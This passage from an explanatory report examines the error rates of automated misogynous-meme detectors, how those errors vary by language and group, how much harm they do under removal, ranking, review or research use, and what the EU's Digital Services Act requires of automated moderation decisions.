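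Reporting a post doesn't always help. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that reviews disputes between users and platforms in the EU. According to Euronews (2026), the centre reviewed 1,400 cases in the year to March 2026 where a platform had left up content reported as hate speech, and it disagreed with the platform in 70% of them. People probably appeal the clearest cases, so platforms' error rate for all reports should be lower. The figure also covers every kind of hate speech, not only misogyny.

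### Race, trans identity and language

No study appears to have compared a meme detector's errors by the race, body size or trans identity of the person posting. This comparison can't be made with MAMI, because its label file doesn't record who posted a meme.

Evidence about moderation in general comes mostly from users' own accounts. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 909 social media users. Trans people, Black people and political conservatives reported more removals than others, but the kind of material removed differed. Conservatives often described losing posts that broke the rules, such as misinformation or hate speech. Black participants often reported losing posts about racism. Trans participants reported losing posts that a platform had classed as adult even though the posts followed its guidelines,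 and posts that criticised a dominant group such as men.

The last kind is the most relevant to misogyny detectors, since a feminist meme about men can contain the same hostile vocabulary as a misogynous one. But the survey relies on people's memories and their judgments of their own posts, and it can't separate decisions by software from those by moderators. The rules themselves can also cause unequal treatment. *Transgender and nonbinary social media users experience disproportionate content removals* (Hindi, 2024) describes a case in which Instagram removed shirtless pictures of two trans users and the Oversight Board asked for public comments. A nudity policy that depends on a person's sex is hard to apply to such pictures even without a classifier.

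Language is an exception, because figures for meme detectors do exist. Hossain's system flagged 4% of harmless Chinese memes and 14% of harmless Tamil ones, and it missed more of the misogynous memes in Tamil. Tamil speakers would therefore have more harmless memes flagged and get less protection from misogynous ones. Hossain attributes this partly to memes that mix English slang with Tamil in Roman letters, which the system's language model represents poorly and machine translation often garbles. The Tamil memes may also be harder to classify for other reasons.

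### What platforms' appeal figures show

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about content or accounts in the EU in two years. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users had contested 165 million decisions, so about 30% of the challenges succeeded.

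That 30% is not an error rate for moderation as a whole. Users are more likely to contest a decision they think is wrong, which makes the figure too high, but many people with a good case never complain. The totals also include spam, fraud and everything else platforms moderate.

Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms more often, in 59% of the cases from April 2025 to March 2026 where it could see the content. It overturned more than half of the decisions it reviewed on nudity and sexual activity, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). In one case, a platform had removed a post about checking oneself for cancer. These cases are an even more selective sample than the complaints that platforms handle themselves. They show that clear mistakes survive a platform's own procedures, but not how common such mistakes are or how many came from software.

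### Removal, ranking, review and research

The harm an error does depends on what happens after the detector flags a meme. The table lists uses from highest to lowest risk.

| Use | Harmless meme flagged | Misogynous meme missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal | Disappears unless the poster appeals successfully | Stays up unless someone reports it |
| Ranking | Reaches fewer people, perhaps without the poster noticing | Keeps its full reach |
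| Queue for human review | Takes up a moderator's time, and stays up if the moderator recognises the mistake | Stays up unless someone reports it |
| Research on prevalence | Distorts an estimate | Distorts an estimate |

Automatic removal would be indefensible with the 2023 classifier, which could delete more than 400,000 harmless memes for every million screened. Even at the error rates of Hossain's Chinese system, automatic removal would delete about 40,000 harmless memes while removing 9,400 misogynous ones.

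Wrongly reducing a meme's reach does less damage than wrongly removing it, but the poster may not notice and so never complain. Small penalties can also add up. If a ranking system places every picture of a woman slightly lower because such pictures get higher misogyny scores, each post loses only a few viewers, but women's posts as a group lose part of their audience.

When people review flagged memes, most of the burden of a false positive falls on the moderator instead of the poster. The volunteers who viewed EXIST's memes spent roughly 15 seconds on each. At that speed, checking everything the 2023 classifier flagged in a million memes would take about 1,800 hours. One flagged meme in 50 would be misogynous, compared with one in 100 if moderators checked memes at random. With the error rates of Hossain's Chinese system, this would take about 200 hours, and one flagged meme in five would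 be misogynous.

A platform can raise the detector's precision by running it only on memes that users have reported. If 20% of the reported memes are misogynous, the precision of Hossain's system rises to 85%, provided that its error rates stay the same. They would probably be somewhat higher, since users rarely report the harmless memes that are easiest to classify. In this setup, the detector would only determine the order in which moderators see the reports.

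Research on prevalence doesn't affect individual posts, but it can still go badly wrong. In the example with 1% prevalence, the 2023 classifier flags 43% of all memes. If q is the share it flags, researchers can correct for the known error rates with

π = (q − F) / (R − F),

which returns the right answer of 1%. The correction fails if the error rates are slightly off. If the true false positive rate on the platform is 0.42 instead of 0.43, the formula gives a prevalence of −1.3%, which is impossible. Having people label a random sample, as Meta does for its own prevalence figures, is more reliable for something this rare.

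### The arguments for and against deployment

The main arguments for using detectors are scale and speed. On a live stream, a decision that comes an hour late is useless. Shukla and colleagues found many errors in their audit but still regard automated moderation as necessary. They want platforms to test the tools thoroughly and state their limits. They also found that general language models given Twitch's guidelines did better than AutoMod, so some of the errors come from using weaker technology when better is available.

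Leaving misogynous posts up also harms people. Rizzi and colleagues cite a UNESCO survey of more than 900 journalists and media workers in 125 countries, in which nearly 73% of the women had experienced online violence. They also cite an EU survey in which 20% of women aged 18 to 29 had experienced sexual harassment online. Neither survey measured the effect of memes or whether a detector would have helped. The Oversight Board's case about a beaten woman is a more direct example, because a detector might have moved that post up the review queue before the reports about it were closed unread.

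Software can also reduce how much abuse people have to read. *MISO-BR* used a language model to sort 614 comments from X and passed only 355 to human annotators. But nobody checked a sample of the other 259, so the number of misogynous comments among them is unknown. A moderation team that relies on a similar filter also can't know what it misses unless it regularly checks some of the posts the filter lets through.

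Critics mostly object to letting a detector decide alone. Munisamy and colleagues write that systems like theirs should not moderate content without human oversight, since mistakes could lead to unjust censorship or leave harmful posts online. Italiani and colleagues make the same point about MEMEWEAVER and add that a detector may flag marginalised communities too often or miss forms of sexism specific to a culture. Dutta and Banducci want human review during politically sensitive events, when sexist and anti-sexist posts both surge. They also want the training data to include examples of counter-speech. *MISO-BR* recommends choosing the threshold to suit how common the targeted content is in the platform's own posts.

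Both sides could probably accept a queue with human review, because it satisfies most of these conditions and still provides much of the benefit. They disagree mainly about automatic removal. Its supporters can fairly argue that human moderators also make mistakes, and that a very high threshold would restrict removal to the clearest cases. That might work for a meme with an explicit threat. But the published tests of meme detectors don't report precision at such thresholds on ordinary posts, so a platform would have to measure that precision before removing anything automatically.

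### What EU law requires of automated decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets platforms remove memes automatically but gives people ways to find out and object. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post or reduces its visibility must tell the poster why. It must state which rule or law the post broke and whether software detected the post or helped make the decision. A woman whose picture a detector demoted should therefore receive a notice, unlike the people The Guardian interviewed before these rules applied.

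Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not decide a complaint by automated means alone. So the law guarantees human involvement only after someone objects. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, including women targeted by memes that a detector missed. Small companies are exempt, which may include some meme websites.

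A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body such as Appeals Centre Europe. According to the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026), its decisions are not binding, but platforms must engage with it in good faith. The centre is still pressing platforms to report consistently whether they have carried out its decisions.

Platforms must also send the reasons for their decisions to a public database and publish regular reports on moderation. The European Commission says a common format now makes it possible to compare how many decisions each platform makes on subjects such as cyber violence. These counts can't show how many decisions were right.

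Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. The largest platforms must report these separately for each official EU language. This could reveal a gap like the one between Hossain's Chinese and Tamil results, although neither is an official EU language. The Act doesn't require separate figures for posts by or about women. A platform whose detector wrongly flagged 43% of harmless memes about women, but only 3% of harmless memes overall, could comply by publishing just the 3% figure.
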